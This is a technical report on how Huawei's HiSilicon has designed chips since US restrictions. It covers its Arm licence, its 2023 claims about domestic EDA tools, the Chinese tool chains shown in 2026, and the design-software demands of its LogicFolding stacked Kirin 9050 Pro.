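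HiSilicon had no licensed AI core to replace because it already had its own Da Vinci cores before the cut-off. It uses them in phone processors and Ascend accelerators. They specialise in multiplying matrices, the main calculation in neural networks. The full-sized version multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices in one step, which takes 16³ = 4,096 separate multiplications. The Ascend 910 of 2019 has 32 of these cores. The Reuters report in teiss' *Britain's Arm continues to chip in support for Huawei* says the chip was built on Arm's architecture, but this can apply only to its general-purpose cores, which run control software and assign work, because the Da Vinci cores have their own instruction set.

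The loss of TSMC affected the phone version more than the loss of any licence. The NPU in the Kirin 9000 had two larger "Lite" cores and one "Tiny" core. HiSilicon dropped one Lite core on SMIC's N+2 process, probably to save area, according to Ahmad and Wagner. It added a second Tiny core in the Kirin 9030. Notebookcheck puts that NPU's peak at 29 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

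### Memory and high-speed interfaces

A processor also needs interface blocks to exchange data with memory and other chips. According to Notebookcheck, the memory interface of the Kirin 9030 Pro has 64 data lines, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits per second. The circuit that sends and receives these signals is partly analogue, so its behaviour depends closely on the transistors and wires of the manufacturing process it was designed for. Engineers can move a processor core to another foundry by repeating synthesis and layout, but they have to redesign much of an interface by hand.

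Chip designers often buy these blocks from Synopsys or Cadence, the same companies that had to stop supplying HiSilicon with software. The Kirin 9030 Pro uses LPDDR5X, a memory standard that came out in 2021, while the Kirin 9000 of 2020 supported the older LPDDR5 and LPDDR4X. Someone must therefore have designed a new interface for SMIC's N+3 process after the cut-off. The designer was most likely HiSilicon itself or a Chinese supplier, but none of the published analyses of the chip cited here identifies it. The public summary of TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis*, which covers the areas of the interface and analogue circuits, does not name a designer either.

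The Kunpeng 920's layout could limit this kind of redesign. HiSilicon put the processor cores on 7 nm dies and put PCIe (the standard connection to graphics and network cards) and several slower interfaces on a separate 16 nm die. It could then move the cores to a newer process without changing those interfaces. The memory interfaces were on the 7 nm dies, however, and Chips and Cheese names no supplier for them or for PCIe.

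Huawei still buys the memory chips themselves from other companies. Those in the Mate 60 Pro came from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung (Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*). By the time of the Mate 80 Pro Max, Huawei was also using memory from the Chinese maker CXMT.

### Why the Arm licence ages more slowly than design software

HiSilicon can use both an architecture licence and an installed design tool without further help from the supplier. But the tool has to work with each new manufacturing process, while the v8 instruction set is the same whichever foundry makes the chip. HiSilicon could therefore use v8 for TaiShan cores at TSMC in 2019 and at SMIC in 2025 without changing the licence. The licence also seems to have covered later additions to v8. WikiChip Fuse's *Huawei Expands Kunpeng Server CPUs, Plans SMT, SVE For Next Gen* reports that, according to Huawei, its first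 TaiShan core supported almost all the features of v8.4, which Arm published years after the licence was signed.

An instruction set can still become outdated if new apps require commands it doesn't have. Randall expected in 2021 that Huawei's v8 licence would "soon be obsolete" as competitors moved to v9. Huawei has still released new v8 processors. It helps that Huawei controls its own phone operating system and can keep v8 as the standard for apps.

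A contract dispute could end even a supposedly permanent licence. Arm terminated the start-up Nuvia's licences in 2022, after Qualcomm bought the company, and demanded that both companies destroy Nuvia's technology, according to Izzition's *Arm, Qualcomm Case Goes to Court Over Arm Architecture Licenses*. Qualcomm, which had its own architecture licence, eventually won in court. Sbeglia Nin (2025) reported in *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm vs. Arm case* that a US judge ruled in 2025 that neither company had breached Nuvia's licence, and that Arm said it would appeal. If Arm terminated Huawei's licence, HiSilicon's engineers would still have the specifications, but Huawei could face lawsuits in the countries where it sells its phones.

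## What did Huawei claim about its own design software in 2023, and what has it shown since?

Huawei first claimed in 2023 that it had replaced American chip-design software for some of its chips. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told an internal meeting on 28 February that Huawei and Chinese partners had "basically" built their own EDA tools for chips at 14 nm and above, and would finish verifying them that year. Chinese media reported the speech on 24 March. Huawei and its suppliers said little about which programs they were using together until the autumn of 2026.

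### What Xu said

Xu was speaking to the teams behind Huawei's development tools, at what Pandaily's *Huawei Completes Localization of EDA Tools above 14nm* translates as a "swearing-in meeting". There is little doubt about his wording. A transcript circulated on social media, and a Huawei representative confirmed it, according to the Bloomberg report in TechCentral. *Huawei achieves breakthrough in EDA tools for chips* (Ma, 2023) reports that Huawei also confirmed the remarks to China Daily.

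The best-known number from the speech is 78 replaced tools, many of which may have nothing to do with chip design. In Pandaily's account, the fullest in English, Xu described three lines of work: hardware, software and chip development. Gao's *Chinese tech conglomerate Huawei makes breakthroughs in EDA tools for 14nm chips*, which follows the Chinese magazine Caijing, spreads the 78 tools across all three. TechNode's *Huawei claims 14nm chip design suite breakthrough* (2023), which follows Caixin, describes them as replacements for American and European hardware and software development tools. Neither description limits the 78 to EDA tools.

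Xu seems to have used "hardware" to mean mainly circuit boards and the equipment around them. His examples included programs for drawing circuit diagrams, laying out dense circuit boards and designing mechanical parts. Huawei needed such programs urgently. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, had recently said that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards in three years. For software, Xu mentioned eleven tools that Huawei had released with partners. The team responsible for these tools had begun to reorganise in 2018, before the US added Huawei to the Entity List.

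These accounts give much less detail about chip design, and none names a program, a partner or a chip. Caixin's *Huawei Develops Chip Design Tool to Counter U.S. Curbs on Tech Exports* (2023) adds only that Huawei worked with several domestic software companies. Investors seem to have guessed at the partners, because shares in Empyrean, a Chinese EDA company, rose by as much as 7% the following Monday. But Empyrean had said only that it had solid ties with major Chinese chip designers and manufacturers, according to TechCentral.

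In the phrase "14 nm and above", "above" means larger sizes, so it covers 14 nm and older processes such as 28 nm and 65 nm. Tom's Hardware reversed this meaning in *Huawei Develops Design Tools for 14nm Chips Amid US Ban*, reporting that Huawei would finish testing software for "14nm and more advanced chips" that year.

Xu told the meeting that many of Huawei's development tools were still unfinished and that the company had to recruit more talent from around the world. He did not claim that Huawei had tools for anything finer than 14 nm, that its tools were as good as those of Synopsys and Cadence, or that HiSilicon had used the new software for a chip on sale.

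### Why 14 nm matters

In early 2023, 14 nm was about four generations behind the best processes on the market but second-best in China, TechCentral noted. Design tools that worked at 14 nm would have covered most of what a Chinese foundry could make for Huawei, apart from SMIC's 7 nm-class chips. They might have been enough for a large share of the 381 chips Huawei later counted.

A developer whose tools work at 14 nm has also dealt with the change to the FinFET. On an older, flat transistor, the designer can choose almost any channel width, and a wider channel carries more current. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around a fin whose size the foundry fixes. Suppose the fin is 40 nm high and 8 nm thick. The gate covers both sides and the top, so each fin contributes

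2 × 40 + 8 = 88 nm

of channel width. The designer can have 88, 176 or 264 nm, but nothing in between. A program that used to adjust widths smoothly now has to choose a whole number of fins, which is a different kind of calculation.

Layout checking becomes harder too. With double patterning, two wires that are too close together for one mask have to go on different masks. If three wires are all too close to each other, two masks can't separate them, and an engineer or the router has to move one. The same problem arises in any closed loop with an odd number of shapes, and such a loop may run through a large part of a block. A checker for an older process can measure one gap at a time, but one for 14 nm also has to find these loops.

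Six months after Xu's speech, Huawei launched the Kirin 9000S, made on SMIC's 7 nm-class N+2 process. N+2 still uses FinFETs, so a good 14 nm tool would have been a useful start. But N+2's wires are finer and have more resistance than those at 14 nm, and the process needs more patterning steps, which add rules about where wires can run and end. The software has to account for all of this, and engineers then have to check its results against real chips made on N+2.

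Preparing a design flow for a new manufacturing process takes time even for experienced vendors. Cadence and HiSilicon agreed in December 2014 to prepare one for 10 nm and 7 nm, and HiSilicon's first 7 nm chips came out in 2018. Huawei could hardly have done the same in the six months before the Mate 60 Pro came out.

### Did Huawei complete the verification?

Xu's deadline for verification was the end of 2023. Later accounts of Huawei's tools do not make clear whether the company met it. For example, TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) and 凤凰网 describe a new trial without mentioning the earlier plan.

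The speech did not explain what "full verification" would involve. Developers of a signoff tool would normally test it first on small circuits with known answers, then on finished designs, comparing its results with those of a trusted program. HiSilicon was well placed to make that comparison because it had years of old layouts and the American tools it had used on them. Finally, developers would manufacture a chip and compare its measured speed and power with the tool's predictions. Each round of manufacturing and measurement takes months, so ten months would have left time for perhaps one or two.

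A new design tool can agree closely with a trusted one and still miss serious errors. Suppose a trusted timing tool finds 1,000 failing paths in an old design, and the new tool finds 990 of them along with 200 false alarms. The false alarms create extra work for the engineers and make the chip slightly larger or increase its power use. The ten missed paths could make the chip fail at its intended speed. A designer may therefore keep the old tool for the final check long after adopting the new one for most daily work.

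Chinese buyers evidently worried about this kind of risk. Ma reported that major Chinese insurers had designed policies to promote the use of domestic chip products, including EDA tools. People familiar with the policies said the coverage could lower chip companies' research and development costs.

The figures from the speech are little help in judging whether outsiders use Huawei's EDA tools, which would be good evidence that the tools work. Xu said that about 200,000 software developers and 197,000 hardware developers used tools from Huawei and its partners every month, and that 203 companies were willing to pay for its software tools, according to Pandaily. Huawei had somewhat more than 100,000 software engineers, so the first number presumably includes outsiders, but neither that number nor the count of 203 companies is specific to EDA. Gao reported that Huawei also planned to offer some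 of its tools through its cloud service, but a customer renting a code-testing tool would not be evidence that Huawei's 14 nm layout checker works.

### Circuit-board tools, investments and research

Qiyunfang belongs to SiCarrier, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment that press reports often link to Huawei. In October 2025, Qiyunfang launched two design programs at a semiconductor fair in Shenzhen, and the launch attracted attention as a breakthrough in Chinese EDA. But the programs are for "electronic engineering", and Yuan Yi, who runs that business at Qiyunfang, gave the example of using them to mount a chip on a circuit board and connect it to other components, according to Luo (2025), in *热点回应丨国产EDA，到底带来怎样的惊喜*.

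They are therefore tools for circuit boards, and a company can't use them to lay out a processor. They resemble the board tools that Xu described in 2023. Qiyunfang may have developed them from Huawei's internal software, but Luo doesn't say whether it did. If it did, other companies can now buy a version of the board-design software that Huawei described in 2023.

Huawei has also invested in Chinese chip-design software through its investment arm, Hubble, which bought stakes in several young EDA companies in 2020 and 2021. They include NineCube, which makes simulation software for radio circuits, and Arcas, which makes formal verification tools. The stakes give Huawei an early say in what these small companies develop, but they aren't evidence that HiSilicon uses the resulting tools. Neither NineCube nor Arcas sells the layout and signoff suite that HiSilicon had to replace.

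Huawei's own researchers have published work on design software as well. A good example is BOiLS, a method that Grosnit and colleagues at Huawei's Noah's Ark laboratory presented in 2021. A logic synthesis program has a set of operations that reshape a circuit, and the result depends on their order. With ten operations and a sequence of 20, there are

10²⁰

possible sequences, far too many to try. Engineers often use a standard sequence for every circuit. BOiLS tries a few sequences, builds a statistical model of which ones work well and uses it to choose the next ones to test. The researchers reported better circuits from fewer trials than earlier search methods achieved on public test circuits.

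BOiLS controls an existing open-source synthesis program, so Huawei didn't have to write a new one for this research. The work shows Huawei employs people who understand synthesis well. It is weak evidence about HiSilicon's production tools, because a company can publish good optimisation research and still lack a timing checker that its chip designers trust.

### Chinese tools, step by step

Huawei disclosed more in September 2026, when Diao Yanqiu, the chief information officer of its semiconductor business, presented a list of the Chinese tools used in the company's first LogicFolding chip project. LogicFolding is Huawei's method of splitting circuits across two bonded layers of silicon. The list gives a tool and a supplier for each step of the design flow, from architecture to signoff, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *合见工软发布下一代EDA智能体及三维设计产品* (2026).

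This list is the closest thing to a public record of HiSilicon's design software, but the newspaper's report names only two of the tools. UVS is a simulator and UVD is a program for tracing faults, both from the Shanghai company UniVista. The report calls them main tools in the chain, but it reads like a UniVista press release.

The report doesn't identify the chip. It may well be the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched within a week of the presentation and which IT之家 describes as Huawei's first LogicFolding chip. If so, HiSilicon used at least some Chinese tools on a 7 nm-class flagship processor. But Huawei may have meant an earlier test chip. A list of the Chinese tools in a project also doesn't rule out American ones, which HiSilicon could have used to check the results.

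Being on the list also means less for a simulator than it would for a signoff tool. Engineers mainly use UVS before they choose any cells from SMIC's library, so the same program can serve a 28 nm chip and a 7 nm one. The size of the design matters more than the manufacturing process. Diao said that Chinese products for this early verification had overtaken foreign competitors in speed and capacity, but the report gives no measurements. HiSilicon can't lawfully receive new versions of American tools, so it is unclear which version he compared them with.

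The table sets out the Chinese tools that reports from 2025 and 2026 name for each step, and what connects each tool with Huawei.

| Step | Tool and company | Connection with Huawei | Node stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and debugging | UVS and UVD, UniVista | On Huawei's list for its first LogicFolding chip | None |
| Emulation | UVHS-2, UniVista | None stated | None |
| Logic synthesis | None named | Huawei says its list covers the whole flow | None |
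| Placement and routing | 3DIC Designer, UniVista | Suited to LogicFolding; no stated use by Huawei | "Advanced" Chinese nodes |
| Extraction | GloryEX, Phlexing | Joint development and a trial on a chip project | None |
| Timing signoff | None named | Huawei says its list covers the whole flow | None |
| Power signoff | GloryBolt, Phlexing | Joint development and a trial on a chip project | None |
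| Layout checks | Argus, Empyrean | Adapted to Huawei's design approach; no stated use by Huawei | None |

None of the named tools has a stated process node in nanometres, so they are hard to compare with the 2023 claim, which specified a node without naming any tools.

A Chinese emulator would be useful to HiSilicon, which can't lawfully get American parts for its ageing emulators. In 2025 UniVista launched the UVHS-2, a hardware system for checking large designs, along with new versions of its simulator and debugger, according to Huanqiu's *EDA国产进阶,合见工软以重大技术革新重塑行业格局* (2025). UniVista said it was the only Chinese company with tools for all of digital verification and for design-for-test, the work of adding circuits that let the factory find faulty chips. The hundreds of customers mentioned in the article are for UniVista's ready-made interface circuits, not its design software.

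UniVista launched its placement tool, 3DIC Designer, on 1 September 2026 as the first Chinese physical-design tool for stacked chips and said it suited Huawei's LogicFolding, 凤凰网 reported. The finished product came too late for the Kirin 9050 Pro, because HiSilicon must have completed that chip's layout months earlier, though it may have had a trial version. Some other work is further from production, such as a Peking University prototype described in Tom's Hardware's *Peking University builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's LogicFolding architecture*.

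Empyrean's Argus checks the physical layout of stacked chips. Digital Today's *China's EDA industry joins Huawei's Tau Scaling 3D chip push* describes it as part of a wider effort by Chinese vendors to support Huawei's approach, and estimates that commercial use is four to five years away. Huawei launched a stacked processor three months after that report, so the estimate can't apply to every tool involved, but it suggests that Argus was not yet a standard production tool in June 2026.

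#### The missing names

The reports name no Chinese tool connected with Huawei for two of the central steps, logic synthesis and timing signoff. Huawei's list presumably has an entry for each. The missing coverage doesn't show that Huawei lacks these tools, because it may prefer to keep its own programs out of the press.

There are some signs that logic synthesis is a weak spot for the wider Chinese industry, though. Empyrean planned to pay 219 million yuan for 50.38% of a smaller company, 奇捷科技, to make up for its own weakness in digital logic optimisation, according to DoNews' *华大九天收购奇捷科技，加速数字EDA布局*. The price values the whole company at

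219 / 0.5038 ≈ 435 million yuan

or very roughly $60 million, less than 2% of Synopsys' annual revenue in 2019. A small company can still have an excellent program, but it has fewer engineers to adapt it when a foundry changes its process. Empyrean would own 73.87% after the purchase, so it already held almost a quarter and presumably knew the product well.

Timing signoff matters most for the question of independence because a timing program that misses a fault can ruin the chip, while a Chinese placement program slightly worse than an American one just makes the chip larger or slower. If HiSilicon still used one old American tool in 2026, timing signoff would be a likely use for it, but the published evidence can't show whether the company did.

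### The tool chain shown in November 2026

More detail about two of the tools came on 24 November 2026, at Huawei's forum on innovation and intellectual property in Beijing. He Qing, the chairman of the Hangzhou company Phlexing, said that Huawei and Phlexing had linked Phlexing's software with other Chinese tools and tested the chain on an actual chip project. 凤凰网 calls the chain 韬EDA. The character 韬 is Huawei's Chinese name for "tau", and Diao's list in September was titled "τ EDA V0.1", so the two presentations almost certainly concern the same chain, and perhaps the same chip.

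Phlexing's first tool, GloryEX, does extraction, the job that Synopsys' StarRC and Cadence's Quantus did for HiSilicon before the cut-off. Small errors matter because the delay of a plain wire depends on the product of its resistance and its capacitance. If GloryEX overestimated both by 5%, the calculated delay would be

1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.10

times the true one, or 10% too long. HiSilicon would then waste area and power on speeding up wires that were already fast enough. If the program underestimated both, the chip might not reach its planned clock speed.

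The second tool, GloryBolt, checks the power supply inside the chip, as Cadence's Voltus did for HiSilicon. For example, if a busy group of processor cores draws 10 amperes through wires with a total resistance of 0.003 ohms, the voltage drops by 0.03 volts. That is 4% of a 0.75-volt supply, enough to slow the transistors noticeably. GloryBolt has to calculate such drops all over the chip. 凤凰网 describes it as a tool for both analysis and signoff.

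Both programs depend heavily on the manufacturing process, so their success on a real chip would be stronger evidence of Huawei's progress below 14 nm than a simulator's place on the list. If the trial was on the Kirin 9050 Pro, the tools have handled a 7 nm-class process.

Huawei and Phlexing have been developing a combined process design kit (PDK) since 2024 that is meant to work across different processes and chip structures. A kit for a single process is not enough when a company stacks two dies made on different processes. The joint work also produced 27 new product functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and another 30 are planned for 2027.

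These numbers are hard to interpret, because a "function" could be a new electrical model or a minor convenience feature. Still, the 64 functions added in two years show that Phlexing is changing its software to suit Huawei. HiSilicon once had this kind of cooperation with Cadence and Synopsys, and an old licence can't provide it. But the steady additions also mean that the tools lacked features Huawei wanted as late as 2026, and that they still lack some.

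According to TechNode, Huawei coordinated chip designers, foundries and packaging companies around the trial. Neither account names the chip or the foundry. They also don't give the size of the design, the number of faults the tools found or missed, or a comparison with American software. It is unclear whether HiSilicon sent the chip for manufacture based on the Chinese results alone or also checked it with a trusted tool.

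### Was this the industry's first complete chain?

He Qing called the work the industry's first successful integration of a domestic EDA tool chain. This seems at first to conflict with Xu's 2023 statement that Huawei and its partners had basically built the tools for 14 nm and above. If they had a complete set then, it seems odd that it would take more than three years for anyone to connect the tools on a real project.

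The two statements are consistent if Xu was talking about separate tools. A company can have a Chinese program for each step and still be unable to design a chip from start to finish with them. Each program has to read the previous program's files, and different programs may interpret the same file slightly differently. Their calculations also have to agree closely.

Suppose the routing program estimates delays 3 trillionths of a second shorter than the signoff tool does. At 2.75 GHz, this is less than 1% of the clock period. But the router stops working on a path as soon as it appears fast enough, so every path left with less than 3 trillionths of a second to spare will fail the final check. On a large processor, that could be many thousands of paths. Engineers then have to repair them one by one or tell the router to leave a bigger margin everywhere, which makes the chip larger. Synopsys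 and Cadence can each tune their own routers and signoff tools to each other. In a Chinese tool chain, several companies have to do this together, and the Yangtse Evening Post calls the fragmentation of the country's EDA industry a weakness.

Taken literally, He Qing's claim would also mean that HiSilicon had never before designed a real chip with a full set of Chinese tools, except perhaps a private set made up largely of Huawei's own programs, which a supplier might not know about or might not count. Xu's speech is consistent with this possibility, since he credited Huawei's own chip-design team as well as its partners.

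The word "first" deserves some caution because the claim comes from the chairman of Phlexing, which sells two of the tools in the chain. He was speaking at an event held by an important customer, and TechNode attributes the claim to him without independent support. Chinese companies may also have completed smaller or older designs with domestic tools without announcing it.

Even so, most likely Huawei had usable Chinese tools for many separate steps in 2023 but needed until about 2026 to make a full chain of tools work on a demanding chip. The version number in Diao's title, V0.1, supports this. Software companies normally give such a number to an early version they expect to change a lot, and few designers would risk a flagship processor on one without a second check.

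Outside observers also had doubts about Chinese design software in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Tau Law exposes China's EDA gap* (2026) referred to the problem in its headline, and TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026) said that Huawei's plans raised questions about its EDA capabilities. Huang Yu, the chief EDA scientist of Huawei's semiconductor business, largely agreed. He told a trade fair in October 2026 that design tools were the biggest challenge for the Tau Scaling Law, according to East Money's *华为黄宇* (2026). He mentioned manufacturing as another.

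## What design software do Huawei's stacked chips need?

On 15 October 2026, Huawei's EDA scientist Huang Yu ranked design tools as the hardest part, ahead of manufacturing, engineering for volume production and system design, according to 凤凰网's *华为半导体EDA首席科学家黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026). Huawei had launched the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro more than five weeks earlier, so HiSilicon had already found some way to design such a chip. The difficulty comes from LogicFolding, which spreads the cells of one circuit over two layers of silicon.

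The factory makes two wafers, each with its own transistors and wires, and joins them by hybrid bonding, which fuses tiny copper pads on the two surfaces. Signals can then cross between the layers much as they would between wiring levels. 凤凰网科技's *韬定律：一面旗和一条路* (2026) reports that Eric Xu compared ordinary stacking to laying one sheet of paper on another, and LogicFolding to folding a single sheet.

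If two dies are separate circuits, two teams can agree where the connections go and then lay out each die with an ordinary tool. In a folded circuit, a path may start at a register on the upper layer, pass through several gates on the lower one and end at another register on the upper layer. The software can't check that path's timing from either layer alone, so it has to handle placement, routing and signoff for both layers as one design.

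### Three demands on the tools

He Tingbo's paper of May 2026 names three things that full-scale LogicFolding requires and that tools built for flat chips don't do adequately.

The software must first divide the circuit between the layers cell by cell. Researchers at Peking University call the usual method "pseudo-3D", according to 钛媒体's *韬（τ）定律对EDA提出哪些新要求?* (2026). In this method, the designer permanently assigns each block to one die after synthesis, and a 2D tool then lays out the dies one at a time. In a "true-3D" flow, individual cells can change layers at any point, and the program can restructure logic across layers.

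The program can't move cells freely, though, because there are too few bonds. Huawei's bonds are 1.5 micrometres apart, so each takes up 2.25 square micrometres. With the N+3 dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured, a small two-input gate is about three gate pitches wide and covers

3 × 57 nm × 228 nm ≈ 0.039 square micrometres

One bond therefore takes up as much room as about 58 such gates. The program has to find the few connections where a crossing saves enough delay to justify a bond. He recommends keeping the distance between bonds below three times the distance between top-level wires. In the new Kirin, these distances are 1,500 nm and 720 nm, a ratio of about 2.1. She would prefer a ratio near 1, which would almost eliminate the extra wiring needed to reach the bonds.

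The second demand is placement in three dimensions under one cost function, the number that a placement program tries to minimize. This might be the total wire length plus penalties for crowding and late signals. If the program calculates a separate cost for each layer, it can't accept a slightly worse lower layer in exchange for a much better upper one. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) describes a free design flow that compromises by repeatedly improving one layer, then the other. Its router then treats the bonds as a special kind of via, the vertical link between wiring levels.

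The third demand is timing. The two layers come from different wafers, sometimes made with different processes, so one may turn out fast and the other slow. Transistors within a single die vary much less. To sign off a flat chip, engineers might check three cases, with slow, typical and fast silicon. Two independent layers have nine combinations and three layers have 27, before the engineers add different voltages and temperatures.

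He writes that the variation affects clock distribution and hold-time margins most. Hold time is how long a register's input must stay unchanged after a clock tick. Suppose the clock signal normally takes 200 trillionths of a second to reach a register on either layer. If one layer is 5% fast and the other 5% slow, the signal arrives after 190 trillionths on the fast layer and 210 on the slow one. New data from the fast layer can then reach the slow register up to 20 trillionths of a second too early and overwrite the old value before the register has stored it. Running the chip at a lower speed doesn't help, because the same tick triggers both events. A chip with this fault is useless unless its clock delays can be adjusted.

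Huawei's new Kirin has circuits that correct the clock signal's arrival time after manufacture, and He credits them with over 5% of the chip's performance. Because of these circuits, signoff software no longer has to predict every difference between the wafers exactly.

#### "Preliminary internal tools"

In May, He said Huawei had "preliminary internal tools" for this work that produced useful results. She called a new tool chain "the single most important enabling investment for the next decade". The passage is part of an invitation to outside researchers and companies, so she had a reason to stress how much work remained. But the rest of the paper promotes LogicFolding, which makes an admission of weakness more believable than another claim of success would be.

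She also promised details of the design method "in the coming months". The summary of the July revision on ChinaXiv, the Chinese preprint server that carries the paper, lists the bonding ratio, production data and a roadmap as additions. A further paper by He in September is about heat. Neither paper's summary mentions design tools.

The three demands apply to full-scale folding, which Huawei hasn't attempted yet. He calls the version in the new Kirin "deliberately conservative" and says engineers folded the circuit only along selected critical paths, the slowest ones, which limit the clock speed. Preliminary tools were evidently enough for that. They may also have been enough for the Kirin planned for 2027, which had been through its first tape-out by July, according to techsoda, in *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

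### Do Huawei's numbers fit together?

He reports that folding shortened the wires of a representative processor core by about 30%, and that the top clock speed rose by nearly 13%. The link between the two depends on the kind of wire. The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, so a wire at 70% of its old length has

0.7² = 0.49

of its old delay, a saving of about half. Designers break up long wires with buffers, small amplifiers that pass the signal on. If each buffer takes a time t_b and there are n equal segments, the delay is roughly

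n·t_b + rcL²/(2n)

The best choice of n grows in proportion to L, and with that choice the delay comes to

L·√(2rc·t_b)

It now grows only in proportion to the length, so a wire that is 30% shorter is 30% faster.

A rise from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz cuts the clock period by 11.3%. If shorter wires explain that cut, the table shows what share of the slowest path's delay must have come from wires. The second row applies if the clock adjustment alone raised the clock speed by 5%, although He gives that figure for performance in general.

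| What shorter wires have to explain | Share of delay, plain wires | Share of delay, buffered wires |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rise in clock speed | 22% | 38% |
| The rise left after a 5% gain from clock adjustment | 13% | 23% |

All four shares are believable for a 7 nm-class chip, so the claimed clock speed doesn't require extraordinary results from the design software. But the calculation can't prove that folding caused the rise, because the 30% is for a whole core rather than its slowest path, and Huawei may have redesigned the cores at the same time.

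HiSilicon can also use the time saved to lower the voltage. In the July revision, Huawei compared the new chip with the Kirin 9030 Pro at equal performance and reported 0.9 volts instead of 1.1, according to techsoda. Switching power depends on the square of the voltage, so this alone would save

1 − (0.9 / 1.1)² ≈ 33%

of it. The revised abstract claims 41% less power at equal performance. Shorter wires and fewer clock buffers could well account for the rest.

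The density claim is slightly too high. He gives a gain of 55%, from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, but

238 / 155 ≈ 1.535

is a gain of 53.5%, as TrendForce also notes. Even the most favourable rounding of the two figures gives only 54.4%.

What Huawei counts matters more than the missing percentage point. It divides the transistors in both layers by the area of one. SemiAnalysis objects that this inflates the result, techsoda reports, and calculates that AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI accelerator, would reach 460 million by the same method. Huawei also says that the core area fell to 62.5% of its previous size. If both layers have that area, the factory has to make

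2 × 62.5% = 125%

as much silicon as before. Folding makes the chip smaller in the phone, but not cheaper to produce.

The density figure also suggests that much of the circuit isn't folded. By Huawei's formula, a full layer of N+2 logic would add about 126 million transistors per square millimetre to the 155 million of N+3, a gain of 81%. The chip's gain is only 53.5%, which leaves a good part of the second layer for other things.

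### What the teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro shows

The Geekerwan teardown of October 2026, which identified an N+3 die and an N+2 die, also showed how HiSilicon arranged the circuit. According to Bùi, the computing die is on top, and copper-to-copper bonds join it to the cache die below, which also holds the interfaces to other chips and the clock-generating circuits.

Each major block spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the execution units, which do the calculations, are on the upper die. The first- and second-level caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. HiSilicon divided the graphics unit, AI unit, camera processor and modem similarly.

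Geekerwan also counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper-filled holes that bring power and signals from the package up through the lower die. The bonds between the two dies are separate and far denser. At a spacing of 1.5 micrometres, about 444,000 of them can fit in a square millimetre.

Each TSV needs an empty zone around it, and together these zones take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area. If that area were 100 square millimetres, for illustration, each TSV would take up 100 square micrometres, enough for well over a thousand small gates. This is hard to reconcile with He's paper, which gives the empty zone as less than 1.5 micrometres. The TSVs may be grouped with a shared margin, or Geekerwan's estimate may be rough. Either way, the placement program has to arrange caches and logic around these zones, and the power checker has to follow the current through the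 lower die to the upper one. 凤凰网 reports that the Phlexing tool chain shown in November is also meant for stacked and hybrid-bonded chips.

The visible division between the dies looks less demanding than the one in He's paper, because an engineer can decide by hand to put the caches below and the arithmetic above. The tools can then lay out each die nearly as usual, with the bonds as fixed entry points and an agreed share of the clock period for each die. The path from a core to its nearest cache and back is often among the slowest in a processor, so splitting it between two dies would count as folding along selected critical paths.

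If the lower die is N+2, moving single cells between the layers would also be awkward. Standard cells are 228 nm high on N+3 and 252 nm on N+2, so a cell that changes layers needs a replacement from another library, with a different size, speed and power consumption. The design software would have to recalculate all three each time it moved a cell. This is possible, but a designer with preliminary tools and a launch date would have good reason to move whole memories instead.

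The teardown doesn't rule out finer folding, because a photograph of the blocks can't show whether a few thousand individual gates in the slowest paths sit on the other die. But on the published evidence, HiSilicon could have designed the Kirin 9050 Pro with ordinary layout tools for each die, an internal program to plan the crossings between dies, and a timing check that covers both. The old American tools could still have done part of the work on each die.

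### Peking University's prototype

Peking University presented a prototype true-3D tool for LogicFolding in late May 2026, within days of He's keynote. According to Tom's Hardware, the tool reduced total wire length on open-source circuits by 30% compared with a conventional flow, and the university also reported better performance and heat behaviour.

That 30% reduction is about what simple geometry predicts. If a square circuit is split evenly over two layers, its area halves and its sides shrink to 1/√2, or 71%, of their old length. Distances within the circuit shrink by 29% on average, and the step between the layers is too short to matter. A poor tool would lose much of this reduction because wires would take detours to reach the bonds between the layers, so reaching 30% is still some evidence that the prototype works well.

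Free software can get fairly close. *Open3DBench* (2025), a public test suite for 3D design programs, reports 24% less wire and 31% better timing than flat designs. In its results, the layout with the shortest wires isn't always the fastest or the most economical. The slowest path limits clock speed, so even a small detour there slows the chip, while long wires in paths with time to spare do no harm. Peking University's 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast a real processor would be. According to Tom's Hardware, chipmakers trust a design tool only after extensive work with foundries and thousands of tape-outs.

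### Would American tools solve the problem?

Synopsys and Cadence both sell software for stacked chips, but Tom's Hardware argues that it addresses a different problem, integrating separate dies in a package. Cadence makes a broader claim for its Integrity 3D-IC platform, that it optimises speed, power, area and cost across the whole stack. Cadence says older methods divide the work between teams too early for anyone to do this.

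Cadence's Integrity platform would probably have made it easier to design the Kirin 9050 Pro as the teardown shows it, with caches on one die and logic on the other. HiSilicon couldn't lawfully get the platform, because Cadence launched it in October 2021, after the US restrictions began. It is much less clear whether Integrity could also spread millions of individual cells over two layers and check every connection between the layers, since Cadence's advertising doesn't establish that it can.

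Academic researchers are still working on this harder task. Park, Ku and colleagues (2021) called design tools essential for industry to adopt chips with very dense connections between layers. Two papers from November 2026 continue the work. *ReSynP3D* (2026) combines restructuring logic with moving cells between layers during placement, and *CU-3D* (2026) presents a complete flow from register-transfer description to layout for 3D chips. Chinese developers can also read this research, but they start further behind in the ordinary parts that a 3D tool still needs, such as extraction and timing.

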